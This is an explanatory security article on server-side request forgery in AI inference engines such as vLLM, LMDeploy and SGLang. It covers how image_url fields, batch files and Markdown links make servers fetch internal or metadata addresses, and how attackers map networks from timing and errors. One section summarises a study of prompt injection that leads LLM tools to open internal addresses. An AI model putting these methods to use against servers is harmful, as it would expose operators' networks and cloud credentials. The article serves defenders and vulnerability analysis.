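# Server-side request forgery in LLM inference engines and vision-language model pipelines

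## What server-side request forgery is

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an outsider choose where a server sends its network requests. Security testers have been finding it in ordinary web applications for more than a decade. It has since appeared in the software that runs AI models, because much of that software will download an image for anyone who sends it a prompt.

An inference engine loads a model onto graphics processors (GPUs) and answers requests over HTTP. vLLM, LMDeploy and SGLang are three open-source examples. Many of the models they run are vision-language models (VLMs), which take pictures as well as text as input. The engines offer an OpenAI-compatible API, meaning they accept requests in the format OpenAI designed for its own service. A program written for OpenAI's models can therefore switch to a private server with little more than a change of address.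 In that format, the image_url field holds either the picture itself, as embedded data, or a web address. If it holds a web address, the engine's media loader (the code that downloads and decodes such files) fetches the picture. If nothing stops that address from pointing into the server's private network, the engine has an SSRF flaw.

### A server that fetches pictures

The flaw is older than VLMs and easier to understand without one. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, gives the example of an application that takes the address of a picture from a visitor, downloads the picture and sends it back. Normally the address is that of a photo on a public site. An attacker can instead supply an address on "localhost", the name every computer uses for itself, followed by the path to an administration area. In the attacker's own browser, that address would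 lead to the attacker's machine, but here the server makes the request, so it opens its own administration area and sends back what it finds.

The application does what its programmer wrote, but the programmer never limited which addresses it can request, so the attacker doesn't need to guess a password or corrupt memory. MDN describes a variant that involves no network. If the download code also accepts addresses that begin with "file", the attacker can request a file from the server's own disk, such as the list of user accounts.

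The attacker sends requests through the server because it sits inside the company's network. Such a network usually connects to the internet through a few gateways, where firewalls block most connections from outside. Databases, dashboards and administration tools behind the firewalls often require no login, because their operators assume that anyone who can reach them is allowed to use them. These systems accept a forged request because it comes from a machine inside the network.

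The harm SSRF can do therefore depends on what the vulnerable machine can reach. An attacker gains very little from it on an isolated machine, but on one in a company's cloud account it may expose the credentials for the company's data. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the security risks of web applications, gave SSRF its own category in *A10:2021* (2021) after practitioners put it at the top of a community survey. Testers had found it in at most 2.72% of the applications they examined, but it rated above average for both ease of exploitation and impact.

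### Internal addresses and the metadata service

An internal address is one that outsiders cannot reach directly. There are three kinds, each with its own reserved ranges in IPv4 and IPv6.

| Kind | IPv4 range | IPv6 counterpart | What answers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0 to 127.255.255.255 | ::1 | The machine itself |
| Private network | 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255; 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255; 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255 | fc00::/7 | Other machines in the same organisation |
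| Link-local | 169.254.0.0 to 169.254.255.255 | fe80::/10 | Devices on the same network link |

Loopback traffic never leaves the machine, so programmers often leave loopback services without a password. *Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, 1996), the standard known as RFC 1918, lists the three blocks of private IPv4 addresses, which together hold just under 18 million addresses. Every organisation may reuse them, so 10.0.0.5 can belong to unrelated machines at different companies. An attacker who puts such an address into a request targets whatever is at that address on the victim's network, and often has to guess what that is.

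*Dynamic Configuration of IPv4 Link-Local Addresses* (Cheshire, 2005) described link-local addresses as a fallback for ad hoc or isolated networks, suitable only for communication between devices on the same physical or logical link. Cloud providers also use them for metadata services, usually at 169.254.169.254. A metadata service is a small web service that gives a rented machine the settings and credentials it needs when it starts. An attacker doesn't have to guess this address, as they would a private one.

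Attackers target the metadata service mainly for its credentials. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer can attach a role (a named set of permissions) to a machine, and any program on that machine can then request the role's credentials from the metadata service. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* includes a sample reply, a few lines of text with an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. AWS rotates the credentials automatically and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

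The credentials are temporary, but someone who copies the two keys and the token can normally use them from another computer until they expire, and an attacker whose forged request still works can fetch the next set. The older version of Amazon's metadata service, IMDSv1, answers a plain GET request, the kind used to download a page or picture. Its successor, IMDSv2, requires a session token that a simple download cannot obtain. AWS warns customers about software that makes HTTP calls on their behalf, such as proxies, page validators and certain XML processors, and a media loader is also software of this kind.

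The Capital One breach of 2019 is the standard example of what such credentials can open. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, scanned millions of addresses belonging to Amazon's cloud customers, obtained credentials from at least 200 entities and took data on 98 million Americans from Capital One alone, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), an appeal ruling on her sentence. In *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, the FBI agent Joel Martini (2019) described a file containing three commands. The first obtained the credentials of a role whose name indicated that it belonged to a web application firewall, the second listed more than 700 of the bank's storage folders, and the third copied data out. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, identified the technique as SSRF. According to Krebs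 on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), the firewall was the server that contacted the metadata service, and its role could read every file in the folders it listed. Amazon believed that Thompson had used SSRF but disputed how much it mattered. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that SSRF "was not the primary factor" and blamed a misconfigured firewall and overly broad permissions, in a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. The two accounts are compatible because the forged request obtained the credentials, while the permissions determined how much the credentials opened. Capital One paid an $80 million fine and $190 million to settle customer lawsuits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

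### What the attacker sees

Thompson's method depended on getting a response back, because an attacker has to see stolen credentials to use them. This kind of SSRF returns the full response, so the attacker can read internal pages more or less as an employee would.

Often the server discards what it downloaded, and the attacker may see only an error message, a status code or how long the reply took. MDN counts these as leaks too. A port with no service behind it typically refuses a connection at once, while an address with no machine may keep the server waiting until it times out. A working service that returns something other than an image may cause a different error. By trying many addresses and comparing the results, an attacker can build a fairly accurate map of a network without reading any of the pages on it.

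In blind SSRF, the attacker can cause the request but learns nothing from the reply, which looks the same whatever happens. Confirming the flaw therefore requires an out-of-band callback, in which the attacker supplies the address of a server they control and watches for a request to it. PortSwigger's training exercise on blind SSRF, *Lab*, uses a shop whose analytics software fetches any address in the Referer header, the part of a web request that names the page a visitor came from. The learner puts the address of a monitoring server there and sends the request. A report whose only evidence is a callback shows that the vulnerable server will contact an outside server, but not that it can reach internal addresses, which a firewall or a partial check may still block.

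Blind SSRF can also do damage directly. If an internal service deletes a record or restarts a machine in response to a plain GET request, it will do so even if the attacker never sees the reply. An attacker can also make the server send enough requests to overload a system.

### Neighbouring attacks

Cross-site request forgery has a similar name, but it abuses a browser. For example, when someone logged in to a bank visits a hostile page, the page can make their browser send the bank a request with their login cookie attached, which gives the attacker the use of their login. SSRF gives the attacker the use of a server's place in the network, and it requires only a server that will fetch an address, not a logged-in victim.

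Remote code execution is more serious than either. It means that the attacker can run programs on the server, and from there can usually do anything the server can. SSRF only lets the attacker make the server send requests. When the server is downloading a picture, the attacker often controls only the address, while the method and headers stay as the programmer set them. In the Capital One case, prosecutors wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) that misconfigured firewalls let outside commands "reach and be executed by the servers", which sounds like remote code execution. If the SSRF account is right, the server carried out a web request. SSRF can still be a step towards running code if an internal service executes whatever a caller submits, but that is a further weakness in the internal service.

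In AI systems, server-side request forgery is most likely to be confused with attacks that work by persuading a model. Many applications give a language model tools, such as one that opens web pages, and an attacker can try to persuade the model to open an internal address. To study this, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a small web application called TicketOracle. They ran five attack scenarios against seven language models and found that susceptibility varied substantially between models. In their analysis, the model usually doesn't create the vulnerability but passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's output, so the outcome depends on both the application's design and the particular model's behavior.

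The flaws in vLLM, LMDeploy and SGLang work differently because the engine fetches the address before the model runs. The picture is part of the model's input, so the server has already sent the request by the time the model can refuse. The accompanying text can be harmless, such as a request to describe the picture. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sort their countermeasures into prompt, model, application and network layers. The prompt and model layers, including system prompts and safety training, cannot protect a media loader that downloads anything. The fix has to be in the engine's code or the network around it. A single product can have both problems if it gives a model a web tool and also runs that model on a vulnerable engine, and fixing one does not fix the other.

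### How flaws are named and scored

When a project's maintainers confirm a flaw, they normally publish an advisory, a public notice describing the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. Projects hosted on GitHub, as these three engines are, tend to publish there, and GitHub gives each advisory an identifier that begins with GHSA. Most flaws also receive a CVE number, a public identifier for a single vulnerability that consists of a year and a serial number. If a fix is incomplete, the remaining flaw generally gets its own CVE number. Several CVE numbers for one piece of code may therefore come from repeated attempts to fix what users would consider a single flaw.

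Advisories usually carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and anything above that as critical. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attack works over a network, whether it needs a login, and how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a formula turns the answers into a number. An SSRF flaw that anyone can use over the network without a login, and that exposes secrets but alters nothing, scores 7.5 if the scorer treats the harm as confined to the vulnerable software, or 8.6 if the scorer decides that the harm falls on a separate system, such as the metadata service. Either answer is defensible for SSRF, so a gap of about a point between two such flaws may reflect only a difference in the scorers' judgment.

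CVSS measures how bad an attack would be but not whether anyone has carried one out. Defenders check that in catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities. The best known is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, run by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. It lists flaws with reliable evidence of real attacks and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. The security company VulnCheck maintains a larger catalogue. An entry is good evidence that somebody has used the flaw, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that nobody has, because catalogues include only attacks that someone notices and reports, and a blind request from an inference server to its own network is easy to miss.

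## How a picture's address becomes a request by the server

A program that wants a picture described sends the inference engine a block of JSON, a text format for structured data, normally at the path `/v1/chat/completions`. The block contains a model's name and a list of messages, and a message can mix text with pictures. Each picture takes this form:

```json
{
  "type": "image_url",
  "image_url": { "url": "a web address, or the picture itself" }
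}
```

The caller writes the string after "url", and an attacker needs no control over anything else.

### Two ways to send a picture

OpenAI's developer guide *Images and vision* explains that a caller can embed the picture as a Base64-encoded data URL instead of giving a web address. Base64 represents binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A data URL starts with "data:" and contains the whole picture in that form, so the engine can decode it without sending a network request, and SSRF cannot happen.

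Web addresses are popular because they are short. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so a 3-megabyte photo becomes about 4 megabytes of text, while its address fits on one line. Sending the address also means a program doesn't have to download a picture that is already online just to upload it again.

When a developer gives OpenAI's own service the address of a picture, OpenAI's machines download it. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, tells developers that the address must be "publicly accessible". On a hosted service this is mostly practical advice, since the provider's machines normally can't reach a customer's private network. When a company runs its own engine, the picture is downloaded by a machine inside the company's network, which can reach private addresses. The engine doesn't restrict downloads to public addresses unless its developers add a check.

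The engines' developers copied the format on purpose. vLLM's documentation describes image input as "supported according to OpenAI Vision API". Sample code in *OpenAI Vision API Client*, from the vLLM fork nm-vllm, shows how little a developer has to change. The program uses OpenAI's client library but replaces the address of OpenAI's service with port 8000 on the local machine and sets the API key to "EMPTY". It then sends the address of a photo on Wikimedia. An engine that accepted only embedded image data would be safer, but it would break existing programs that send addresses.

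### From the address to the model

The media loader in vLLM is a class named MediaConnector. The source code that vLLM published shortly after its first repair shows the path a picture takes through it:

1. The engine passes the string from the image_url field to a function named `fetch_image`, which passes it on to `load_from_url`.
2. A parser splits the string into its parts. These include the scheme (the "https", "data" or "file" at the start) and the host (the name or number of the machine to contact).
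3. The scheme determines what happens next. For "http" or "https", the engine sends a GET request to the address and reads the whole reply into memory. For "data", it decodes the embedded picture. For "file", it opens a file on its own disk, but only if the operator has set aside a folder for this and the file is inside it. Any other scheme produces an error.
4. A decoder turns the bytes into an image, by default in red, green and blue.

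The engine then converts the image into the numbers that the model takes as input, and the model begins its answer.

Nobody can tell from an address alone whether a server will return a picture. An address ending in "cat.jpg" may lead to a list of passwords, and many photos have addresses with no file extension. The decoder is the first component that can check whether the reply is a picture, and it runs after the download. If the reply isn't a picture, decoding fails and the engine reports an error without running the model, but the internal service has already received and answered the request.

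The attacker controls only the address, so they can choose the host, port, path and any parameters after a question mark, but cannot add a header or attach data. They can therefore read a page on an internal dashboard or query IMDSv1, but cannot send commands to services that accept them only by POST, the kind of request that carries data.

One prompt can cause several downloads because it can contain several pictures. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 in a single request. vLLM operators can set a limit, and a sample command in the documentation sets it to two. On a server with a high limit, an attacker could try many internal addresses with one prompt.

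### LMDeploy's missing check

LMDeploy had the simplest form of the flaw. Up to version 0.12.2, the `load_image()` function checked only whether its input string began with "http" before starting the download, according to GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory.

That condition only separates web addresses from the other kinds of input that the function accepts. It doesn't check whether an address is safe, and an internal address starts with "http" just as a public one does. The function then passes the string to `requests`, a Python library for web requests, which contacts whatever host the string contains. The code never looks up the host's IP address or compares it with the ranges reserved for internal addresses. Another function in the same file, `encode_image_base64()`, had the same flaw, so fixing `load_image()` alone would not have removed the vulnerability.

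Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud security company, found the flaw and tested it on February 4, 2026. He started a web server on port 8889 of his own machine, called `load_image()` with a loopback address that led to it, and saw the request arrive. The request's User-Agent header, which identifies the caller's software, was typical of a browser on Windows, so someone reading an internal service's logs could mistake the request for a colleague's visit.

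The test address contained the text "stolen_data=AWS_SECRET_KEY", but this was only a label that the test supplied, and no key was stolen. Stepansky also called the function directly instead of sending a chat request to a running server. His test therefore proves that the loader would contact an internal address, which is the flaw itself, but it doesn't demonstrate the last step of the attack in the advisory, in which the attacker "receives cloud credentials". For that step, the reply would have to get back to the attacker even though it is a list of credentials and not a picture.

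*CVE-2026-33626*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, links to version 0.12.3 as the patched release. That version fixed the original fault, but attackers could still use redirects to bypass the new check in versions up to 0.14.0, according to OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764*.

### vLLM's MediaConnector

vLLM had disclosed much the same flaw four months before Stepansky's test. It affected versions 0.5.0 to 0.10.2, according to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities. In those versions, `load_from_url` and its asynchronous twin (a version that lets the server do other work while it waits) would send a GET request to any host.

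vLLM's developers had already thought about hostile addresses, because the loader restricted the "file" scheme. An operator had to name a folder with the option `--allowed-local-media-path` before the engine would open any local file for a caller. The "http" scheme had no such limit. A caller who couldn't read a file on the server's disk could still make the server request the same information from an internal web service.

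The advisory warns that in llm-d, a system that coordinates groups of vLLM servers, an attacker might make vLLM call an internal service and report false figures for the KV cache, where an engine stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. The coordinating software might then add or remove servers for no reason, or even shut the system down. This is possible only if some service accepts such a report in a GET request, and the advisory doesn't identify one that does. Even if none does, there is still the more general danger that vLLM can contact neighbouring services that require no login.

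vLLM's repair, in version 0.11.0, was an allowlist. An operator can use the option `--allowed-media-domains` to list the only hosts from which the engine may download media. But the option does nothing until the operator sets it. In the repaired code, the engine compares the host with the list only if the list contains something, and by default it is empty. An operator who upgraded to 0.11.0 and changed no settings still had a server that would fetch internal addresses.

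The person who reported the flaw seems to have wanted a stricter fix. The longer version of the advisory in Miggo's *CVE-2025-6242* proposes that an empty list should force administrators "to explicitly enable external media fetching". Its sample code doesn't do this, because it also skips the comparison when the list is empty, but it does look up the host's IP address and reject any in a private range. vLLM adopted the comparison with the list but not the test for private addresses, which would have protected operators who never touched the setting. A scanner that checks only version numbers will therefore mark some exposed vLLM servers as fixed. Attackers could also bypass the allowlist itself until version 0.14.1, which repaired the flaw described in OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026).

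### SGLang's image_url flaw

On July 30, 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published six flaws in SGLang. One of them, CVE-2026-15974, is in the handling of image URLs, like the flaws in LMDeploy and vLLM. SGLang's chat endpoint does not sanitise the image_url field, so an attacker can use it to reach internal metadata, secrets and services.

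The flaw is broader than the other two because it also lets attackers read local files. vLLM's MediaConnector opens local files only from a folder that the operator has chosen, and LMDeploy's advisory covers only network requests. An attacker who can read files on an inference server may find passwords and keys there, without needing to reach a metadata service or a poorly secured machine on the network.

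Sources disagree about whether an attacker needs to log in. CERT/CC wrote that exploiting the six flaws does not require authentication "in most cases", but did not specify the exceptions. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15974* (2026), which tracks changes to the official record, shows a severity score of 6.5, added a day later and based on an attacker having low-level privileges. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15974*, which the security company labels as AI-generated, also describes the attackers as authenticated.

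Whether an attacker needs to log in almost certainly depends on how the operator has set up the server. CERT/CC's description of another of the six flaws refers to SGLang servers on which the operator has configured no API keys, so the engine can run without them. Anyone who can reach the chat endpoint on such a server can send a picture's address. If the operator requires a key, the attacker needs one, but any ordinary user's key should work. Even Wiz's page lists obtaining credentials as a step only "if the instance requires authentication". The severity score assumes that the server requires a key. That assumption accounts for the entire one-point difference from LMDeploy's score of 7.5, since all the other inputs to the formula are the same.

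It is unclear whether SGLang has since fixed the flaw, because no public record names a fixed version. CERT/CC reported that no patch existed at publication. OSV's *CVE-2026-15974* (2026) lists v0.5.15 as the last affected version and gives no fixed one. "Last affected" here means the newest version that the record covers, so later releases may also be vulnerable. The vulnerability tracker HOL (2026) found on November 3, 2026, that the record had not been modified since August 4. Wiz's page lists a fix as available, but it names no version and advises users to install one "that includes a patch". This is weak evidence of a fix, given that several other records list none. Operators should assume that SGLang is still vulnerable until its maintainers name a fixed release.

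### Audio, video and batch files

Many models now also accept audio and video, which engines download the same way as pictures. In vLLM, `fetch_audio` and `fetch_video` call the same `load_from_url` function as `fetch_image`, so the flaw in versions 0.5.0 to 0.10.2 affected all three. An application that filtered only picture addresses would still have been exposed through audio and video. Because the function was shared, vLLM's developers could add the allowlist in one place and cover every kind of media that passed through it.

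The developers then added code that bypassed it. vLLM's batch runner processes a file of prepared requests instead of answering callers one at a time. Each line is a JSON request, which can ask for a recording to be transcribed or translated. Callers normally upload the recording, but a line of JSON can't include a file upload, so they replaced the `file` field with `file_url`. Like `image_url`, it accepts either a web address or embedded data.

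The runner passed this address to a new function, `download_bytes_from_url`. According to Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the advisory that includes the code, the function used the address's scheme to decide whether to decode or download, and sent a GET request to any web address it received. It didn't check the host, the port or the target of a redirect. Anyone who could add a line to the batch file could therefore make the server contact its own network. Usually fewer people can add to a batch file than can send a chat message, but a company that runs batch jobs for its customers may process files written by strangers.

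NVD's *CVE-2026-34753 Detail* (2026) lists versions from 0.16.0 up to, but not including, 0.19.0 as affected. MediaConnector gained its allowlist in 0.11.0, so the project introduced this flaw after it had disclosed the earlier one and written a defence against it. A GitHub pull request (2026), or proposed code change, repaired the flaw by applying the existing allowlist to the batch runner. An automated reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, noted that the proposed code would still permit every domain if the list were empty.

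The same problem recurred in the code for a single model. A processor in vLLM prepares pictures and sound in the form that a particular model needs, normally using media that MediaConnector has already downloaded. The processor for MiMoV2Omni downloaded pictures and audio itself, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (August 2026). It never checked the allowlist or the restriction on local files, so even if an operator had set both correctly, an attacker could bypass them and read any file that the vLLM process could read. vLLM fixed this in version 0.26.0.

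An attacker may not need a media field. Hugging Face's inference engine, Text Generation Inference (TGI), searched prompt text for Markdown image links. GCVE's *GHSA-J7X9-7J54-2V3H* (2026) describes how version 3.3.6, when serving a vision-language model, downloaded whatever such a link pointed to while it was still validating the prompt, even if it later rejected the request. An application that removed every image_url field but passed on its users' text unchanged would not have prevented the download. The advisory classes the flaw as resource exhaustion because TGI read the entire reply into memory and then copied it, but the flaw also let an outsider choose an address to which the server would send a request.

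Video makes that kind of overload easier to cause. SecureLayer7's *mistral.rs* describes another engine, mistral.rs, that downloaded pictures, recordings and videos without a size limit. If the other server never stopped sending, memory filled up until the operating system killed the engine. The engine could also save every frame of a video to disk as a separate picture, which for a three-minute clip at 60 frames per second means 10,800 pictures. Blocking internal addresses doesn't stop this attack, because the hostile file can be on a public server.

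### The same flaw in other software

TGI also had the plain image_url flaw. VulnCheck found that its `fetch_image` function did not check for private, loopback, link-local or metadata addresses, and an attacker needed no login. The flaw affects versions through 3.3.7. An official fix is unlikely because Hugging Face archived the project's repository on March 21, 2026, nearly four months before OSV's *CVE-2026-63086* (2026) appeared on July 16. Text Generation Web UI, a program for running models through a browser, had a similar flaw in its own OpenAI-compatible API, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in Text Generation Web UI* (2026). The severity score for that flaw is based on an attack by a logged-in user.

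The flaw can also exist without an inference engine, as it did in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Developers often want to know how many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) a prompt will use before they send it. For a picture, the number depends on its dimensions. Under one of OpenAI's formulas, each square of 32 by 32 pixels counts as one token, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels uses 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens before any adjustment for the model. LangChain downloaded the picture to find its dimensions.

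The request therefore came from the server that ran the application, even if the model ran at OpenAI, so a company with no GPUs or inference engine could still have this flaw. According to Corgea's copy of the LangChain advisory, it is a blind SSRF with a default timeout of five seconds, and the maintainers rated it low severity. NVD's *CVE-2026-26013 Detail* lists 1.2.11 as the first version without the flaw.

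LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers, had an SSRF flaw that let a logged-in user redirect a call meant for a provider to a server of the user's choice, according to NixOS's *LiteLLM*. The redirected call included the company's credentials for that provider, so the attacker didn't have to reach an internal address or read a reply. Restrictions on image_url would not have helped, because the fault was in the parameters that route a request.

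The table lists the flaws for which the public records give version numbers.

| Product | CVE number | What the caller controls | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, MediaConnector | CVE-2025-6242 | Addresses of pictures, audio and video | 0.5.0 to 0.10.2 | 0.11.0, once the operator sets an allowlist |
| vLLM, batch runner | CVE-2026-34753 | file_url | 0.16.0 to before 0.19.0 | 0.19.0 |
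| vLLM, MiMoV2Omni processor | CVE-2026-73560 | Addresses of pictures and audio | Before 0.26.0 | 0.26.0 |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-33626 | image_url | Up to 0.12.2 | 0.12.3 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-15974 | image_url | Up to at least 0.5.15 | No fixed version on record |
| TGI | CVE-2026-63086 | image_url | Through 3.3.7 | None; project archived |
| LangChain | CVE-2026-26013 | image_url | Before 1.2.11 | 1.2.11 |
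| LiteLLM | – | Routing parameters | Before 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 |

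## What the attacker can learn from the response

An attacker who wants to steal credentials through an image request needs text from the metadata service to pass through software that expects an image and then appear in the model's answer. vLLM's source code suggests that the text would not reach the answer, but there is less evidence about LMDeploy.

### When the reply is not a picture

In vLLM's image code, the function `load_bytes` passes whatever the server downloaded to `Image.open` from Pillow, a widely used Python image library. Pillow checks whether the data starts with the opening bytes of a format it knows, such as the eight bytes that begin every PNG file. A few image formats are plain text, but they also have recognisable openings. A list of credentials doesn't start with any of these, so Pillow rejects it with an error.

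If the download isn't an image, the error reads "cannot identify image file", followed by a label for the object in memory that holds the download. vLLM's media loader passes this message unchanged to the code that answers the caller. The label identifies the object but includes none of its contents. An attacker who requested credentials would learn that something had responded and that the response wasn't an image. The credentials would have been in the server's memory, but neither the model nor the attacker would see them.

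vLLM also has an optional cache, which saves each download to disk before the decoder runs. If an operator has turned it on, the credentials could remain in the cache folder after the request fails. An attacker would need another flaw to read them there.

The label used to include the object's address in memory. Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory so that attackers can't predict where anything is. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 returned the address to the client, which cut the number of positions an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could combine this leak with a memory bug in a JPEG 2000 decoder to run code on the server. The attack didn't require SSRF, since a corrupt picture embedded in the prompt causes the same error.

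vLLM's developers fixed the leak by stripping addresses from error messages. Six days after writing that code, they added endpoints in the format of Anthropic's API that returned errors without it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) lists versions up to 0.23.0 as affected. Kai Aizen, who reported the problem, reproduced the leaked message, and it contains nothing from the file that failed to decode.

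It is less clear what LMDeploy returns after a failed decode. A public test for the flaw, written for an automated scanner by theamanrawat (2026), in *LMDeploy*, suggests an answer. The scanner gives LMDeploy the address of a callback server and reports a vulnerability only if the callback arrives and the chat request returns status 200, the code for success. Callback servers normally reply with a short text, so the test can work only if LMDeploy reports success even when the download isn't a picture. LMDeploy would then be continuing without the picture, or with a blank one in its place, and the attacker would get an ordinary answer that reveals less than vLLM's error. This is weak evidence, because the test's own metadata marks it as unverified, although the page that hosts it has a "Verified" label.

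CERT/CC's description of the SGLang flaw, which mentions reaching secrets, leaves open whether the caller ever sees them.

### Internal pictures

If the fetched file is a real image, it passes the decoder and the model will describe it. Company networks contain many such images, including monitoring graphs, camera snapshots and scanned invoices. An attacker can ask the model to transcribe every word and number in them. This is the only channel through which vLLM returns the content of an internal page by design. The same attack works with recordings if the model accepts audio.

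The attacker still has to know or guess the picture's exact address, and the internal service has to return the picture without requiring a login. The model may also misread text in the picture, and a single wrong character makes an access key useless, though it matters little in an invoice.

An attacker can obtain text if another service first turns it into an image. Some companies run an internal tool that takes the address of a web page and returns a screenshot. If the engine could reach such a tool, and the tool could reach the metadata service, the model might include the credentials from the screenshot in its response. An attacker can't count on this because it depends on a second badly restricted service.

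### Error messages and response times

According to OSV's entry on the first vLLM flaw, an attacker who can't read internal pages can still map the network from response times and errors.

vLLM's download code makes the timing unusually easy to interpret, because it repeats some failed downloads and not others. It retries after a refused connection, a timeout or a server error (a status code of 500 or above). It doesn't retry after a client error such as 404, "not found". Each new attempt has a longer timeout, and the pauses between attempts grow as well.

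Suppose an attacker tries several ports on one internal machine, and the engine makes three attempts at each request. The first timeout is 5 seconds, the first pause between attempts is 1 second, and both double each time. A closed port refuses every connection at once, so the request takes only the two pauses, 1 + 2 = 3 seconds. With a filtered port, a firewall discards each attempt without replying, so the engine also waits out all three timeouts and the request takes 5 + 1 + 10 + 2 + 20 = 38 seconds.

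| What is at the port | What the engine encounters | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed) | Three refusals | 3 seconds |
| A firewall that discards requests (filtered) | Three timeouts | 38 seconds |
| A web service without the requested page | Status 404, no retry | Almost none |
| A web service that returns text | A decoding error, no retry | Almost none |
| A service that doesn't speak HTTP but replies | A malformed response or a dropped connection | Up to 3 seconds |
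| A service that doesn't speak HTTP and stays silent | Three timeouts | 38 seconds |

The developers added retries to cope with busy hosts, but the retries also make closed ports easier to recognise. Without them, a refused connection and a 404 would both take a few milliseconds, and a remote attacker could hardly tell them apart.

Timing alone can't distinguish a silent service from a filtered port, or a web service that returns a server error from a closed port. The error message can often distinguish them. According to Aizen's report, vLLM's general error handler returns the text of the error with memory addresses removed, so the attacker should be able to tell a refused connection from a timeout or a malformed reply. The MySQL database sends a greeting as soon as a client connects, and Python's HTTP libraries can quote such an unexpected first line in their errors, which might reveal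 the database's version.

Sysdig, a cloud security company that recorded an attack on a decoy LMDeploy server, wrote in *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) that services such as Redis and MySQL returned enough of an error to confirm an open port. This is plausible, but Sysdig doesn't show the error. If LMDeploy reports success after a failed download, as the scanner test implies, attackers have to rely on timing to tell whether a port is open.

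Some of vLLM's error messages reveal the operator's settings. If a caller names a host that isn't on the allowlist, the message lists every allowed host. An attacker needs that information to disguise a forbidden address as a permitted one. The error for a local file outside the permitted folder includes that folder's path. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73555* (2026), vLLM's errors for badly formed requests also disclosed file paths and a username before version 0.26.0, though these errors were unrelated to downloads.

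### The out-of-band callback

A callback confirms the flaw even if the engine returns the same answer every time. It normally also gives the attacker the public IP address that the server's outbound traffic uses. vLLM puts its exact version number in the User-Agent header, so the attacker can look up which flaws that version still has.

The callback can't carry stolen data out, because the attacker writes the whole address before the server fetches anything and the media loader doesn't copy text from one download into the address of another. In the attack Sysdig recorded, the callback address was a bare host name with nothing attached, although Sysdig describes the domain as an "exfiltration" endpoint.

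### Does one request yield cloud credentials?

Sysdig writes, "One successful IMDS fetch can compromise the cloud account." The LMDeploy advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), implies the same risk with a single sample request to Amazon's metadata service.

The path in the advisory, which Sysdig's attacker also requested, would return only the name of the machine's role, even with no decoder in the way. The credentials are one level further down, at an address that includes that name. An attacker therefore has to read the name in the first reply, or guess what the customer called the role, before requesting the credentials, and then has to be able to read that reply too.

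None of the published demonstrations for LMDeploy shows what the server returns to the attacker. Stepansky's test in the advisory and the scanner test confirm that the server made a request, but they don't examine the text of its answer. Sysdig's decoy recorded an attacker's requests, which are good evidence of what the attacker wanted but no evidence of what a real server would have returned. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* describes a later flaw as exposing internal content "through the model pipeline", but gives no example.

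Other AI software may well return the entire response. The vulnerability tracker CVEfeed lists a public repository about the Vercel AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. According to the repository's description, a download function "returns complete response body from internal services". A program that receives the raw bytes does not need to decode them as an image.

Credential theft through a single image request is unproven in LMDeploy and, judging by the image-handling code, unlikely in vLLM. Sysdig's advice to replace the credentials of exposed LMDeploy servers is still sensible, because replacing them takes little effort and nobody has ruled out the theft.

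### Harm that needs no response

A GET request that changes something on an internal service does damage even if the attacker never sees the response, and vLLM's retries can make it worse. If the service acts on the request but then returns a server error, vLLM repeats the request, so one image URL could restart the same machine three times.

Large downloads can also exhaust the engine's memory, because vLLM's code sets no size limit and stops them only when they time out. At 1 gigabyte per second, a realistic speed between machines in a data centre, a download can reach 5 gigabytes within a 5-second timeout and 20 gigabytes within the third attempt's 20-second timeout. A prompt with several pictures multiplies the total.

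A size limit on downloads would help against large files, but not against a file that is small until the engine unpacks it. vuln.today's *Vllm CVE-2026-25960* (2026) lists another vLLM flaw, in which a single small piece of compressed audio can use up a worker's memory and crash it.

### Why the severity scores disagree

The official severity scores reflect the uncertainty about what the attacker gets back. CVE-2026-25960 lets an attacker bypass vLLM's allowlist with an address that two pieces of software read differently. Databases score it at 5.4, 7.1 and 9.8, ranging from medium to critical. LMDeploy's redirect flaw, CVE-2026-63764, also has differing scores, 7.7 and 9.2. These aren't directly comparable with the vLLM scores because they use CVSS 4.0, which rates harm to the vulnerable software separately from harm to other systems, while the vLLM scores use CVSS 3.1.

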